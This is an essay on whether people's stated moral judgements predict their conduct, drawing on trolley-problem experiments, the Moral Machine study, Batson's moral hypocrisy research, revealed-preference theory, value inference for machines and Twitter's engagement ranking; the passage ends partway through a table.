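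The same feature can also hide disagreement. Two jurors who both answer 6 may want very different things to happen to the company, which the scale can't record. Dollar awards also contain information that the ratings lack. People were no more outraged by large companies than by medium-sized ones, but they awarded about $1 million against large companies and $526,000 against medium-sized ones, apparently because it takes a larger fine to affect a larger company. All the cases involved injured customers, so people might agree less about, say, racial discrimination. Exxon funded the study, and large companies have an interest in evidence that juries are erratic, but the explanation fits what psychologists had long found in experiments with lights and noises.

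Letting jurors talk does not solve the problem. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) describes a later study in which about 3,000 people deliberated in small groups. In 27% of cases, the group's award was at least as high as the highest amount any member had favoured before deliberating. The 1997 paper suggests asking jurors for a punishment rating and converting it into dollars with a formula based on a large sample. In the typical case, this more than halved the error in predicting the whole sample's median award. The method would make awards more consistent, but someone would still have to decide whether the public's median is the right amount.

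### Whom a self-driving car should spare

A short list of options can give people too little freedom in how they answer, whereas jurors who answer in dollars have too much. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.61 million decisions from visitors to a website about self-driving cars. In each scene, a car could not avoid a fatal accident, and visitors clicked on whichever of two outcomes they preferred. The victims differed in features such as age, sex, fitness, social status and number. The young had a chance of being spared 49 percentage points higher than the old, so visitors spared them about three times in four. Visitors also preferred, less strongly, to spare women, fit people and people of high status.

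These preferences conflict with official German guidelines from 2017, which prohibit self-driving cars from distinguishing between people by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues warned that governments that refuse to favour children should expect a strong backlash when a self-driving car kills children, though they did not say that governments must follow public opinion.

Visitors to the Moral Machine website could not say that a self-driving car should ignore age or sex. To test whether this mattered, Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the US and UK directly how to program the cars. When one group had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women, but when another group could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% chose equal treatment.

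At most 2.1% of the second group wanted cars to favour either sex. If the groups were alike, nearly everyone in the first group who chose women would have preferred a car that ignores sex. Their answers may still have been sincere. A forced choice records which way a person leans but not how strongly, so a weak preference that most people share looks the same as a strong one.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), the original team points out that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in "treat equally", which made equality sound more attractive than it would as "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had anticipated this with a second study, in which the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. The original team notes that support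 for equality was 16 to 27 points lower in this study than in the first on half of the questions. It was still 92.6% for sex, 88.8% for fitness and 84.7% for social status, although 53.1% now wanted cars to favour people who were obeying the law.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who, after making their decisions, had used sliders to show how much each feature should matter. The midpoint, which meant equal treatment, was the most common position for sex, fitness and social status, but not for age, where most people still favoured the young. The researchers found a clear conflict with the original results only for social status, where visitors had favoured the rich in their decisions but not on the sliders.

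The sliders are a weaker test than they appear, because each one started at an estimate based on the visitor's own forced choices. Someone who left a slider alone, or moved it only a little, would seem to confirm those choices. The pattern was the same among people who had moved the slider, which partly addresses this problem, but their sliders had also started at such an estimate, and they had just decided who should die in 13 scenes.

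The two teams' data conflict less than the exchange suggests. Both show that when people can choose equal treatment for sex, fitness and status, they usually do. The data conflict mainly over age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and the elderly equally, while the slider responses leaned towards children. The question with three options seems more relevant to someone writing rules for cars, because a manufacturer can build a car that ignores age. The forced choice is still evidence of what people would want if ignoring age were impossible.

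### Numbers that barely register

Even when people can give any answer, they may not respond much to the quantities in a question. In a 1992 study, people were willing to pay roughly the same amount to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. This tendency for valuations to rise very little with the number helped is called *scope insensitivity*. It is strongest when each person sees only one number, as Hsee's explanation would predict. People may also be reacting to the thought of a single suffering bird, or deciding how much they can spare for a good cause.

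Scope insensitivity makes it risky to calculate a value per unit, because the result depends almost entirely on the number the researcher put in the question. If everyone offers $50, the calculated value per bird is 2.5 cents for people who read about 2,000 birds and 0.025 cents for people who read about 200,000.

The same problem affects surveys that ask how much happiness would outweigh a given amount of suffering. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) asked Americans to imagine a world of 1,000 people, some as happy as if they were falling in love and the rest suffering as if under torture. On average, participants said that about 75% of the people would have to be happy for the world to be better than nothing, or three happy people for each unhappy one. The researchers warn that this ratio may depend on how they framed the question, and that participants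 may have required more happy people only because they thought torture is more intense than falling in love.

A second experiment, with 356 people, therefore used a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss imaginable. Mild suffering was −1 and mild happiness was +1. The last column below shows what the answer would be if equal amounts of happiness and suffering cancelled out.

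| Happiness and suffering in the imagined world | Average share who must be happy | Happy people per unhappy person | Share if equal amounts cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both extreme | 72% | 2.6 | 50% |
| Both mild | 65% | 1.8 | 50% |
| Mild happiness, extreme suffering | 82% | 4.5 | 99% |
| Extreme happiness, mild suffering | 62% | 1.6 | 1% |

The answers changed in a sensible direction, but by far too little. With mild happiness, making the suffering a hundred times worse raised the required number of happy people per unhappy person only from 1.8 to 4.5. Read literally, the last row implies that suffering counts about 160 times as much as an equal amount of happiness, while the row above it implies that suffering counts about a twentieth as much. Participants probably hold neither view. They seem to have started from the idea that a good world needs a comfortable majority of happy people,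 then adjusted a little for intensity.

The response format can also change the average answer. Suppose one person thinks a world needs one happy person for each unhappy one, and another thinks it needs 99. As percentages of people who are happy, their answers are 50% and 99%, which average 74.5%, or about three to one. As ratios, their answers average 50 to one. Caviola and colleagues' result could therefore come from a population in which hardly anyone thinks three to one is right.

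Other questions have produced much higher figures. In a pilot study by the same team, 172 people said what ratio they would need before pushing a button to create a new world, and the average was about 100 to one. In a smaller pilot that Caviola and colleagues cite, 14 people considered causing one person a minute of intense pain to give others a minute of intense pleasure. All but one said that no number of people enjoying it would be enough. These answers do not measure the same thing as the 75%, because people may object to the act of creating a world or hurting someone even if they think the result would be good.

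The word "positive" may also have raised the 75%. Two experts reviewed the research for The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions evaluations of published studies. According to Reinstein's summary of their reviews, one of them, Stijn Bruers, suggested also asking what mix would make the world overall *negative*. If people said that 75% would have to be unhappy, they would be treating happiness and suffering alike and demanding a clear margin before calling a world good or bad. The other reviewer noted that in a related experiment, at most 35% of participants correctly worked out the total happiness or unhappiness of the populations they were comparing.

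The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* nevertheless draws a large conclusion from these surveys. It cites another of Caviola and colleagues' experiments, in which people preferred a happy civilisation of 10,000 to one of 1,000, but preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. For unhappy populations, they preferred the smaller one, and this preference grew stronger as the numbers rose. The group infers that a representative government would prioritise preventing vast numbers of miserable lives over creating vast numbers of happy ones.

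Scope insensitivity alone would not produce this pattern, since it should weaken both preferences instead of reversing one and strengthening the other. People may really believe that extra happy lives add less and less value. They may also have been thinking about overcrowding, although the instructions said there would be enough resources and several Earth-like planets to live on. The median answer for the ideal size of a happy civilisation was 1.5 million people, about the population of one large city, so it is hard to believe that most participants took in those instructions.

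## What people say is right and what they do

Nearly all the answers described so far affected nobody, because the trolleys and the damages against companies were hypothetical. To find out how such answers relate to conduct, researchers have to create or find choices that do affect someone.

Researchers have to decide which answers to compare with conduct, because an answer can be a judgement of what is right or a forecast of what the speaker will do. If a man says that nobody should smoke around children, admits that he will probably do it tonight, and then does, his forecast was right but he broke his own rule. A woman who expects to step in if she sees a fight, and then freezes, made a wrong forecast, but she may still be sincere about what she ought to have done.

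### Money against another person's pain

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave each of 20 people £20, which they could spend to spare a stranger from electric shocks. In each of 20 rounds, the participant could pay up to £1. Paying the full pound prevented the shock, and paying nothing led to the strongest one. Participants had already met the stranger and felt a mild sample shock. After each choice, they watched a video of the stranger's hand reacting. At the end, a random draw multiplied the money they had left by up to ten, so they could win as much as £200. The stranger was working for the researchers, and the videos had been recorded beforehand.

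Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said they would keep, on average, £1.53 of the £20. Only 7% said they would keep anything. The people who chose for real kept an average of £12.52, and all of them kept something. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74% expected the opposite, that participants would inflict *less* harm when the shocks were real.

Part of this gap probably comes from the answers each group could give. In the written version, people were asked whether they would spend their £20 to stop all the shocks or keep it. If two of the 26 readers kept all the money and the rest kept none, the average kept would be £1.54 and the standard deviation £5.43, almost exactly the published figures. So the readers seem to have made a single all-or-nothing choice, while the real participants could compromise in every round.

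A second study supports this suspicion. FeldmanHall and colleagues tested three more imaginary versions, each closer to the real one. In the first, 63 people read a longer description. In the next, 18 people worked through all 20 rounds on a screen. In the last, 15 people also met the stranger and felt the sample shock, so only the money and the later shocks were imaginary. People kept more money at each step, and the last group kept about as much as those who had made the choice for real.

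The researchers' explanation is that people given a bare description have to imagine the situation for themselves, and they fall back on the rule against hurting others because nothing makes the money tempting. If so, answers to a hypothetical question can predict conduct quite well when the question is detailed enough. But the groups were small, so if answers varied about as much in both, a difference of £3 between the last imaginary version and the real one could easily have gone unnoticed.

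Some participants may have kept the money because they doubted that the shocks were real. The researchers excluded four people who expressed serious doubts, and the 15 who believed most firmly still kept £11.75. But no participant in either study said what would be right, so someone who kept £12 may have thought all along that she should have spent it.

### One mouse or five

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) gave students at Ghent University a choice much closer to the trolley problem. The students entered a room with two cages wired to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter said the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. When the time ran out, the experiment ended and no mouse got a shock.

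Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% did not press the button that would spare five mice by harming one. Of another 83 students who only read about the set-up, 34% said they would not press it. Students were more willing to sacrifice one mouse for five when they thought the harm was real.

An earlier experiment found the reverse, so this is not a general rule. In 2014, Natalie Gold and colleagues gave people in Britain and China a choice about meals for children in a Ugandan orphanage. Five children would each lose a meal unless the participant clicked a switch to make one other child lose a meal instead.

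| Choice | Would refuse to redirect the harm (hypothetical) | Refused to redirect it (real) |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks to mice, Belgian students | 34% | 16% |
| Lost meals, British participants | 9% | 20% |
| Lost meals, Chinese participants | 27% | 51% |

In a reply to critics, Bostyn and Roets (2019) point out that the meals would not have existed without the experiment, so the children were better off whatever anyone chose, and that the outcome came weeks later on another continent. Any of these differences could matter, but nobody has varied them one at a time, so it is unclear in which direction answers to a new hypothetical question would mispredict what people do.

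The mouse experiment is better known for a second result, which compares students' moral judgements with their choices. One to two weeks before entering the lab, the students who faced the cages had rated how morally appropriate it would be to make the sacrifice in ten trolley-style dilemmas, on a scale from 1 to 5. The 83 students in the hypothetical group rated the same dilemmas just before they read about the mice. In that group, each extra point of approval multiplied the odds of saying one would press the button by 2.14, which would raise a 66% chance to 81%. Among students who faced the cages, the odds ratio for pressing it was only 1.35 and not statistically significant.

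Students who scored higher on primary psychopathy approved more of sacrifices in hypothetical dilemmas, as in the 2015 studies by Kahane and colleagues, but their scores also did not significantly predict whether they pressed the button. The earlier approval ratings did predict how students felt. For each extra point of approval, students reported about 0.6 points less doubt and 0.7 points less discomfort on 7-point scales. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that research on hypothetical dilemmas is useful for understanding moral thinking but has "little predictive value for actual behavior".

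Afterwards, the students said they had been 55% certain, on average, that no shock would come. Most had still felt very uncomfortable, and leaving out the 12 who had been completely certain did not change the results. Even so, the students' doubts about the shock meant that their choice was only partly a real one.

### Objections to the mouse experiment

Evans and Brandt (2019) noticed that the original analysis never compared the two groups directly. The link between approving of hypothetical sacrifices and choices about the mice was significant in one group but not in the other, which does not show that the links differed. When they tested the difference, it was far from significant (*p* = 0.32). With the groups combined, approval of hypothetical sacrifices did predict choices about the mice.

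Bostyn and Roets accept that the study was too small to settle whether the link differs between the two groups. They maintain that it was large enough to show that the real group had no link, because it had at least a 97% chance of detecting one as strong as the hypothetical group's. This is hard to reconcile with the published statistics, which imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.7 for the real group's odds ratio. That range includes both 1, which would mean no link, and 2.14, the hypothetical group's odds ratio. The timing of the ratings also favoured a link in the hypothetical group, whose members had just given their ratings and may have tried to be consistent with them.

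Plunkett and Greene (2019) object to the scoring. Students had rated the sacrifice and the refusal separately, whereas in most studies people give one answer weighing the two against each other. When Plunkett and Greene subtracted one rating from the other, the difference came close to being a statistically significant predictor of the real choice (odds ratio 1.56, *p* = 0.077). Bostyn and Roets reply that subtraction loses information, since someone who approves of both options gets the same score as someone who disapproves of both. They add that a weak link would hardly change their conclusion. Both sides could be right, because a link too weak to predict anyone's behaviour can still show that the dilemmas measure something relevant to it.

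A more basic objection is that people who judge what is right are not predicting what they would do. The researchers used the ten dilemmas to ask how appropriate a sacrifice would be. A student could think that pressing the button and leaving it alone are both acceptable, and choose either one without contradicting her answers. Another could think the sacrifice wrong and make it anyway in a panic. To find a gap between judgement and conduct, the researchers would have had to ask whether pressing the button in front of the mice was right, and they did not.

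In a later version of the meals experiment, Gold and colleagues recorded both what participants judged right and what they did. Participants could save five children's meals by clicking a switch or, in an imitation of the footbridge case, by dragging a photograph of another child into the path of the threat. Significantly fewer people judged the dragging permissible than the clicking, but the numbers who did each did not differ significantly. Judgements of rightness were still related to what people did.

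Making a case real can also change people's judgement of it. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (2014) turned an imaginary game show into an actual one and asked whether someone should press a button that would redirect a loss. In the real game, more people said that a player should press it than said that an audience member should. In the imaginary game, the difference went the other way. When someone's real act doesn't match their hypothetical judgement, they may therefore have changed their view of what is right rather than failed to live up to it.

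Plunkett and Greene also think critics expect the wrong thing from trolley cases. In their view, the cases are useful because the same people respond differently to the switch and the footbridge, and this contrast reveals processes that everyone shares. They compare demanding predictions about individuals to criticising a visual illusion for failing to measure eyesight. This is a good defence of the research they have in mind, but it doesn't support using a person's answers to describe that person's values.

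### Shocks to people and lost bonuses

Bostyn later replaced the mice with human volunteers, and this time the shocks were real. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies with 794 participants. Each participant met three people who were working with the researchers and had electrodes on their wrists. Two of them would get a painful but safe shock unless the participant chose to have the third shocked instead. Bostyn explains in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality* that this choice meant walking up to the third person, looking them in the eyes and pressing a button on their shoulder.

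Participants' answers to hypothetical dilemmas two weeks earlier predicted their choices. The research paper says they did so "moderately", while Bostyn's essay for general readers calls the connection "only very modest". Either way, the result is more favourable to hypothetical dilemmas than the one from 2018, and it comes from about four times as many people. Neither the volunteers' gender nor how close participants stood to them made a significant difference to participants' choices.

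After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again with the same volunteers. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Someone who shocked the single volunteer in the first round and the pair in the second would look like a utilitarian at first and an opponent of utilitarianism afterwards, although one principle of fairness could explain both choices. Other participants gave reasons that fit neither theory. Some thought two people suffering together would at least have each other, and some did not want to be responsible for choosing the victim.

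Bostyn adds that people's first choice did not predict their second. Two-thirds of them chose the same way twice, which is about what we would expect if the two choices were unrelated and 79% of people picked the more popular option each time.

In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) tested whether answers could predict choices over a much longer period. The 301 online participants had answered hypothetical trolley questions four to five years earlier. In the new task, the trolley threatened bags of money, each representing another participant's $1 bonus. With five bags on the main track and one on the side track, for example, pulling the lever would destroy one bonus instead of five.

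People who had always chosen the smaller loss in the old questions were 13 percentage points more likely to choose it in every new question, after controlling for age, sex, reflective thinking and a few other traits. It is impressive that any link lasted so long, given that 14% of verdicts in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study crossed the midpoint of the scale within a week.

But the 13 points come from twelve scenarios, and in half of them one track was empty. People could avoid any loss in those six, so a wrong choice suggests carelessness or spite rather than a moral objection to sacrifice. In the other six, which had bags on both tracks and so resemble the trolley problem, the link was only 7 points. It narrowly missed significance even on a one-tailed test, which is more lenient because it counts only effects in the predicted direction. About 87% of participants chose the smaller loss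 in all six, so there was little variation to predict.

The stakes were also very low. According to the instructions, one group would be drawn at random, and one member's decision in that group would count. If there was only one group drawn, each participant had about a one-in-300 chance of affecting anyone's bonus. The study shows that answers given several years apart are related, but its "consequential" choices were close to hypothetical.

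### Ethics professors and coin tosses

All of these experiments put people in situations they had never faced. In everyday life, people have time to form habits that fit their principles. If anyone acts on their considered views, one might expect professional ethicists to.

In 2014, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust published a survey of 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields. It covered eight issues, including voting, giving to charity and answering students' emails. Ethicists held stricter views on some of these issues. Views differed most on regularly eating the meat of mammals, such as beef or pork. But ethicists did not behave clearly better than both of the other groups on any of the eight issues.

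| Group | Called it morally bad | Ate it at their last evening meal | Share of the rest who must have eaten it, if nobody who called it bad did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics professors | 60% | 37% | 93% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% | 60% |
| Professors in other fields | 19% | 45% | 56% |

Some of the ethicists who disapproved of eating meat very probably ate it, although the first two figures alone don't show this. The 37% who ate meat could all belong to the 40% who saw nothing wrong with it, but then 93% of that group would have eaten beef, pork or similar meat on a single evening. That is hard to believe when the equivalent figure for the other groups is about 60%. Those who disapproved but ate meat may not have been breaking their own rule, since the question was about eating it *regularly*.

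Compared with the other groups, individual ethicists' behaviour matched their views best on voting and worst on charity. A later survey of 417 professors in German-speaking countries again found that ethicists mostly behaved no better than their colleagues. The exception was vegetarianism, where ethicists held stricter views on meat and reported eating less of it.

The psychologist Daniel Batson studied *moral hypocrisy*, the desire to appear moral without making the sacrifices that being moral requires. In experiments that he and colleagues published in 1997, each participant privately assigned two tasks, one to themselves and one to another person. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull. In the first experiment, 16 of the 20 participants gave themselves the raffle task, but only one said that this was the most moral thing to do.

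In the next experiment, the researchers provided a coin and told participants that most people thought tossing it was the fairest method. Ten of the 20 participants tossed it. Nine of those ten gave themselves the better task, as did nine of the ten who didn't toss it. The chance of a fair coin favouring at least nine of ten people is only about 1%, so some of those who tossed it must have ignored the result or decided afterwards what heads meant. Those who tossed the coin also rated their decision as more moral than those who didn't. In a later experiment, people who sat facing a mirror used the coin fairly.

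These groups were tiny, but the pattern is informative. People who cared nothing for fairness would have had no reason to toss a coin in private. The mirror presumably reminded participants of a standard they already held, so their conduct without it was poor evidence of what they believed was right. Whether it was better evidence of what they *valued* depends on how much weight conduct deserves compared with words.

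### How noise shrinks the link

A weak correlation between answers and acts does not have to mean that people ignore their principles. Suppose that each recorded answer is a person's lasting standard plus random error, and that each act is a lasting tendency plus random error. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to everything else, they leave the covariance between answers and acts unchanged but make both of them more spread out. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so it gets smaller. Since reliability is the share of the variance that is not error, the result is:

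**observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of answers × reliability of acts)**

Suppose people's answers to one dilemma have a correlation of 0.20 with what they do on one occasion. A plausible reliability for the answers is 0.66, which Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found when they repeated dilemmas after a week. A single act depends heavily on mood, distraction and chance, so suppose its reliability is 0.30. The square root of 0.66 × 0.30 is about 0.44, so the true correlation between people's standards and their tendencies to act is 0.20/0.44, or about 0.45. Under these assumptions, even a perfect link between the two would appear as a correlation of only about 0.44.

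The answer depends heavily on the assumed reliability of the act:

| Assumed reliability of the act | True correlation implied by an observed 0.20 |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.26 |
| 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.10 | 0.78 |
| 0.05 | 1.10 |

The last value is impossible, since no correlation can be greater than 1. A low enough guess can make a weak correlation look strong, so the correction is only as good as the evidence for the reliabilities.

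That evidence is hard to get for real choices, because when people choose twice, the first choice can affect the second. This happened in the experiment with human volunteers, where many participants switched deliberately to make up for their first choice. The formula would treat those switches as random error.

Observing many different acts would reduce this problem. If any two of a person's acts correlate at 0.30, the average of ten has a reliability of 0.81, by the same formula used for a test with many questions. The observed correlation in the example would then rise from 0.20 to 0.33. Most of the experiments described here record a single choice or a few similar ones in one session, so they are likely to understate how far people's standards guide their conduct in general.

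Noise is a less convincing explanation for differences in averages. Random answers to a yes-or-no question pull the result towards 50%, but more than half of the readers would have had to answer at random to turn a true refusal rate of 16% into the 34% that Bostyn and colleagues found in the hypothetical version. Correcting the correlation for noise also doesn't help anyone predict what a particular person will do next. Even if the true correlation is 0.45, a forecast of one act from one answer has to rely on the observed correlation of 0.20.

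## Whether conduct is better evidence of values than words

When people say one thing and do another, many economists would go by what they do. In *revealed-preference theory*, which began with a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson, economists infer preferences from choices. In the simplest version, they assume that someone who takes X when they could have had Y thinks X is at least as good as Y.

The best argument for judging values by conduct is that acting on a value usually means giving something up. People can look kind by telling a researcher that they would give up £20 to spare a stranger pain, without losing any money. In FeldmanHall and colleagues' experiment, almost everyone who read about that choice said they would give up the money, but everyone who faced it kept some. Because giving up the £20 is a real loss, people who care little about strangers will rarely do it just to look kind.

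A revealed-preference theorist can use what people say as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences notes that giving an answer is also behaviour, and that a wish for privacy or status may influence it. On this view, a survey answer that flatters the respondent is good evidence that the respondent wants to look good.

### What a choice leaves out

The best-known critic of this approach is the economist Amartya Sen. Peter and Schmid (2005) say in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* that his 1977 essay *Rational Fools* depends on a distinction between self-interest, sympathy and commitment. In Sen's example, quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), your concern about others being tortured is sympathy if knowing about it makes you sick. It is commitment if knowing about it makes you no worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to act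 to stop it.

Someone who acts from commitment may choose what is worse for them, so their choices are a poor guide to their welfare. This matters less to a researcher studying moral values, who hopes to find people acting on principle even when it leaves them worse off. But the act alone doesn't reveal the motive. A man who gives £20 at a dinner where everyone else is giving may be doing it to protect his reputation. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes Sen as saying that anyone with no use for distinctions between their interests, welfare, moral views and actual choices "must be a bit of a fool". He was complaining that economists use a single ranking to describe all four.

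Social norms also affect choices. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a dinner guest, Erna, can have the last apple in the basket or nothing, and politely takes nothing. If the basket had also held an orange, she would have taken the apple. Read literally, her choices show that she prefers nothing to an apple and also an apple to nothing. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims or norms.

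Beliefs cause a similar problem, because someone who eats a soup without knowing that it contains beef has not shown a preference for beef. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) replies that the theory can take beliefs into account when describing the options and still treat preferences as patterns in behaviour. Erna's options would then be "taking the last piece of fruit" and "taking one of two", and her choices would no longer conflict. This defence is reasonable, but it gives up some of the advantage conduct was supposed to have over words. To describe the options correctly, an observer has to know how Erna sees them, and the easiest way to find out is to ask her.

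People also make choices they think are bad. Someone might prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but two apples in 51 days to one in 50. If their tastes stay the same, they will want the one apple instead when day 50 arrives. Both choices are conduct, so an observer who trusts conduct over words still can't tell which one reflects the person's values.

### Someone who calls eating meat wrong and eats it

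Suppose that Anna tells a researcher that eating meat is wrong, then has beef for dinner. There are at least four ways to understand this:

| Reading | What Anna thinks | What else we would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Insincerity | Eating meat is fine, but saying so would look bad | She defends eating meat when she answers anonymously |
| Weakness | Eating meat is wrong, and she is trying to stop | She regrets the meal and avoids keeping meat at home |
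| Ignorance | Eating meat is wrong, and this dish has none in it | She sends the dish back when someone tells her |
| A standard for judging but not for living | Eating meat is wrong, but she has no plans to stop | She votes for stricter laws on farming and orders beef again |

Anna's dinner shows that her words were false only if she was insincere. If she was ignorant, it shows almost nothing about her values. If she was weak-willed, it shows that she likes beef, which she might have admitted anyway.

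The last reading is the hardest to assess. On this reading, what Anna cares about differs from what she thinks is right, so her dinner is better evidence of how much she cares, while her words are better evidence of what she thinks is right. Some would object that she can't really believe that eating meat is wrong if the belief never affects what she eats. But people often accept that they ought to give more to charity without intending to, and they don't seem to be lying.

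Weakness can also be hard to distinguish from having no plans to stop. If Anna has regretted her dinner every night for twenty years and never tried to change it, "weakness" may be too generous a description. Any of the four readings could also fit the ethics professors who apparently ate meat while calling it bad.

### The same behaviour from opposite values

The further evidence about Anna helps only if we make assumptions about people, such as that they tend to regret their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that some assumption like this is unavoidable. They were studying whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them, and they made the task as easy as possible by supposing that the machine already knows what a person would do in every situation. Their argument has four steps:

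1. Behaviour comes from a person's values together with a way of turning values into choices, which they call a *planner*. The planner includes all of the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes.
2. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both the values and the planner.
3. Any values at all can fit the behaviour if the planner is right. For example, the planner could ignore the values and produce the same behaviour regardless.
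4. If some values and planner fit, so do the opposite values with a planner that pursues the reverse of whatever values it is given. The two reversals cancel out.

Suppose Anna can have beef or lentils, and always has beef:

| Value of beef | Value of lentils | Way of choosing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the better option | Beef |
| 0 | 1 | Takes the worse option | Beef |
| 0 | 0 | Takes beef whatever it is worth | Beef |

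Watching Anna at more meals would not help, because an observer can reverse her values for every meal and still predict each choice correctly.

Opposite values can lead people to the same act even when they choose sensibly. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who can beat her hand only if he has two particular cards. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want to win the money and think he is unlikely to have those cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he does have them. We could learn more by watching her play when she knows what Bob is holding, but only if we assume, for example, that she still wants the same thing.

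### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. By this measure, the absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible. "Anna takes beef whatever it is worth" is hardly longer than a description of what Anna does. No explanation that fits can be much shorter than that description, because anyone who has the explanation can work out the behaviour from it. Reversing an explanation adds only two minus signs, so a preference for simplicity can't rule out the opposite values either.

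A realistic explanation has to include more, such as which of Anna's choices are mistakes and how strongly each of her biases affects her. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that these details make it longer than the absurd explanations. The proofs they do give require a mild condition, which is that simple operations, such as adding a minus sign, are short in the programming language used.

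What would settle the matter is what they call *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The most common one is that people choose better options more often than worse ones. One version sets the odds of choosing beef over lentils at:

***e*^(value of beef − value of lentils)**

If Anna has beef at three meals out of four, the odds are 3 to 1, so beef is worth about 1.1 units more to her than lentils. This assumption rules out the reversed values, but under it every regular weakness counts as a preference. If Anna plans to have lentils at every meal but gives in and has beef at three out of four, the formula still gives beef the higher value.

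Another possible assumption is that people are usually right when they calmly call one of their own choices a mistake. Anna's regret would then be evidence that choosing the beef didn't reflect her values. A third approach is to look at how someone reaches a decision. If Alice considered only the cards, she probably wanted the money. This approach would require knowing what goes on in her head and what it represents.

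This does not by itself make words better evidence than conduct. Speaking is behaviour too, so Anna's statement would also fit someone who thinks eating meat is fine and always says the opposite of what they think. Taking people at their word is a normative assumption, though usually a good one. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge each other's values all the time and often agree, and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. Anna's values may therefore be easy enough to discover, but only by adding assumptions to what she says and does.

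### Clicks and stated preferences on Twitter

Social media companies often assume that people want to see whatever they engage with. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or spending at least two minutes on it. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether this ranking gave users what they said they wanted.

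In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

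Overall, people rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those political tweets also expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations). Across the whole feed, the algorithm's tweets were more hostile to the other political side (0.24) and left readers feeling worse about that side (−0.17).

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform when the algorithm selects their tweets than when they see the most recent ones. Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm caters to people's behaviour but not to their stated preferences. Their results support this for political tweets, but for tweets in general, people's stated preferences also slightly favoured the algorithm. The study did not record what its participants clicked on, and the evidence about behaviour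 comes from Twitter's tests on other users, so it can't show how often a person engages with tweets they say they don't want.

The researchers then took the roughly twenty tweets collected for each person and built a third feed from the ten that the person most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, and fewer of them were hostile to either political side. But this was mainly because people had rejected tweets from their opponents and attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed.

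So asking people what they want does not simply bring out their better nature. Milli and colleagues discuss research on Facebook which found that ranking by engagement showed people more posts from others of their own race or religion, while ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. In politics, though, people may favour their own side on reflection as well as on impulse. The third feed is only a rough guide to what a real platform would show, because the algorithm had already picked about half of the available tweets. People might have welcomed polite posts from their opponents if more had been available. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and people did not see more posts from their own side.

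### Why someone might keep scrolling

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models how what users engage with can differ from what they prefer, even when a company only wants them to be happy. It compares the company to a party host whose guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might reasonably refill the bowl, while the guest hopes that someone will take it away.

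In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. Each post has a probability *p* of triggering the impulsive side, which makes the user go on to the next post without considering whether to stop. After each post, the reflective side still wants more with probability *q*. Until it has had enough, each post is worth *v* on average. Every post also takes time that would be worth *W* if the user spent it on something else.

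The reflective side wants 1/(1 − *q*) posts on average. Once it has had enough, the user goes on until a post fails to trigger the impulsive side, which adds *p*/(1 − *p*) posts that are worth nothing. This gives:

**length of visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)**

**net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)**

Here are some results if *v* is 2 and *W* is 1:

| Kind of content | *q* | *p* | Posts per visit | Net benefit |
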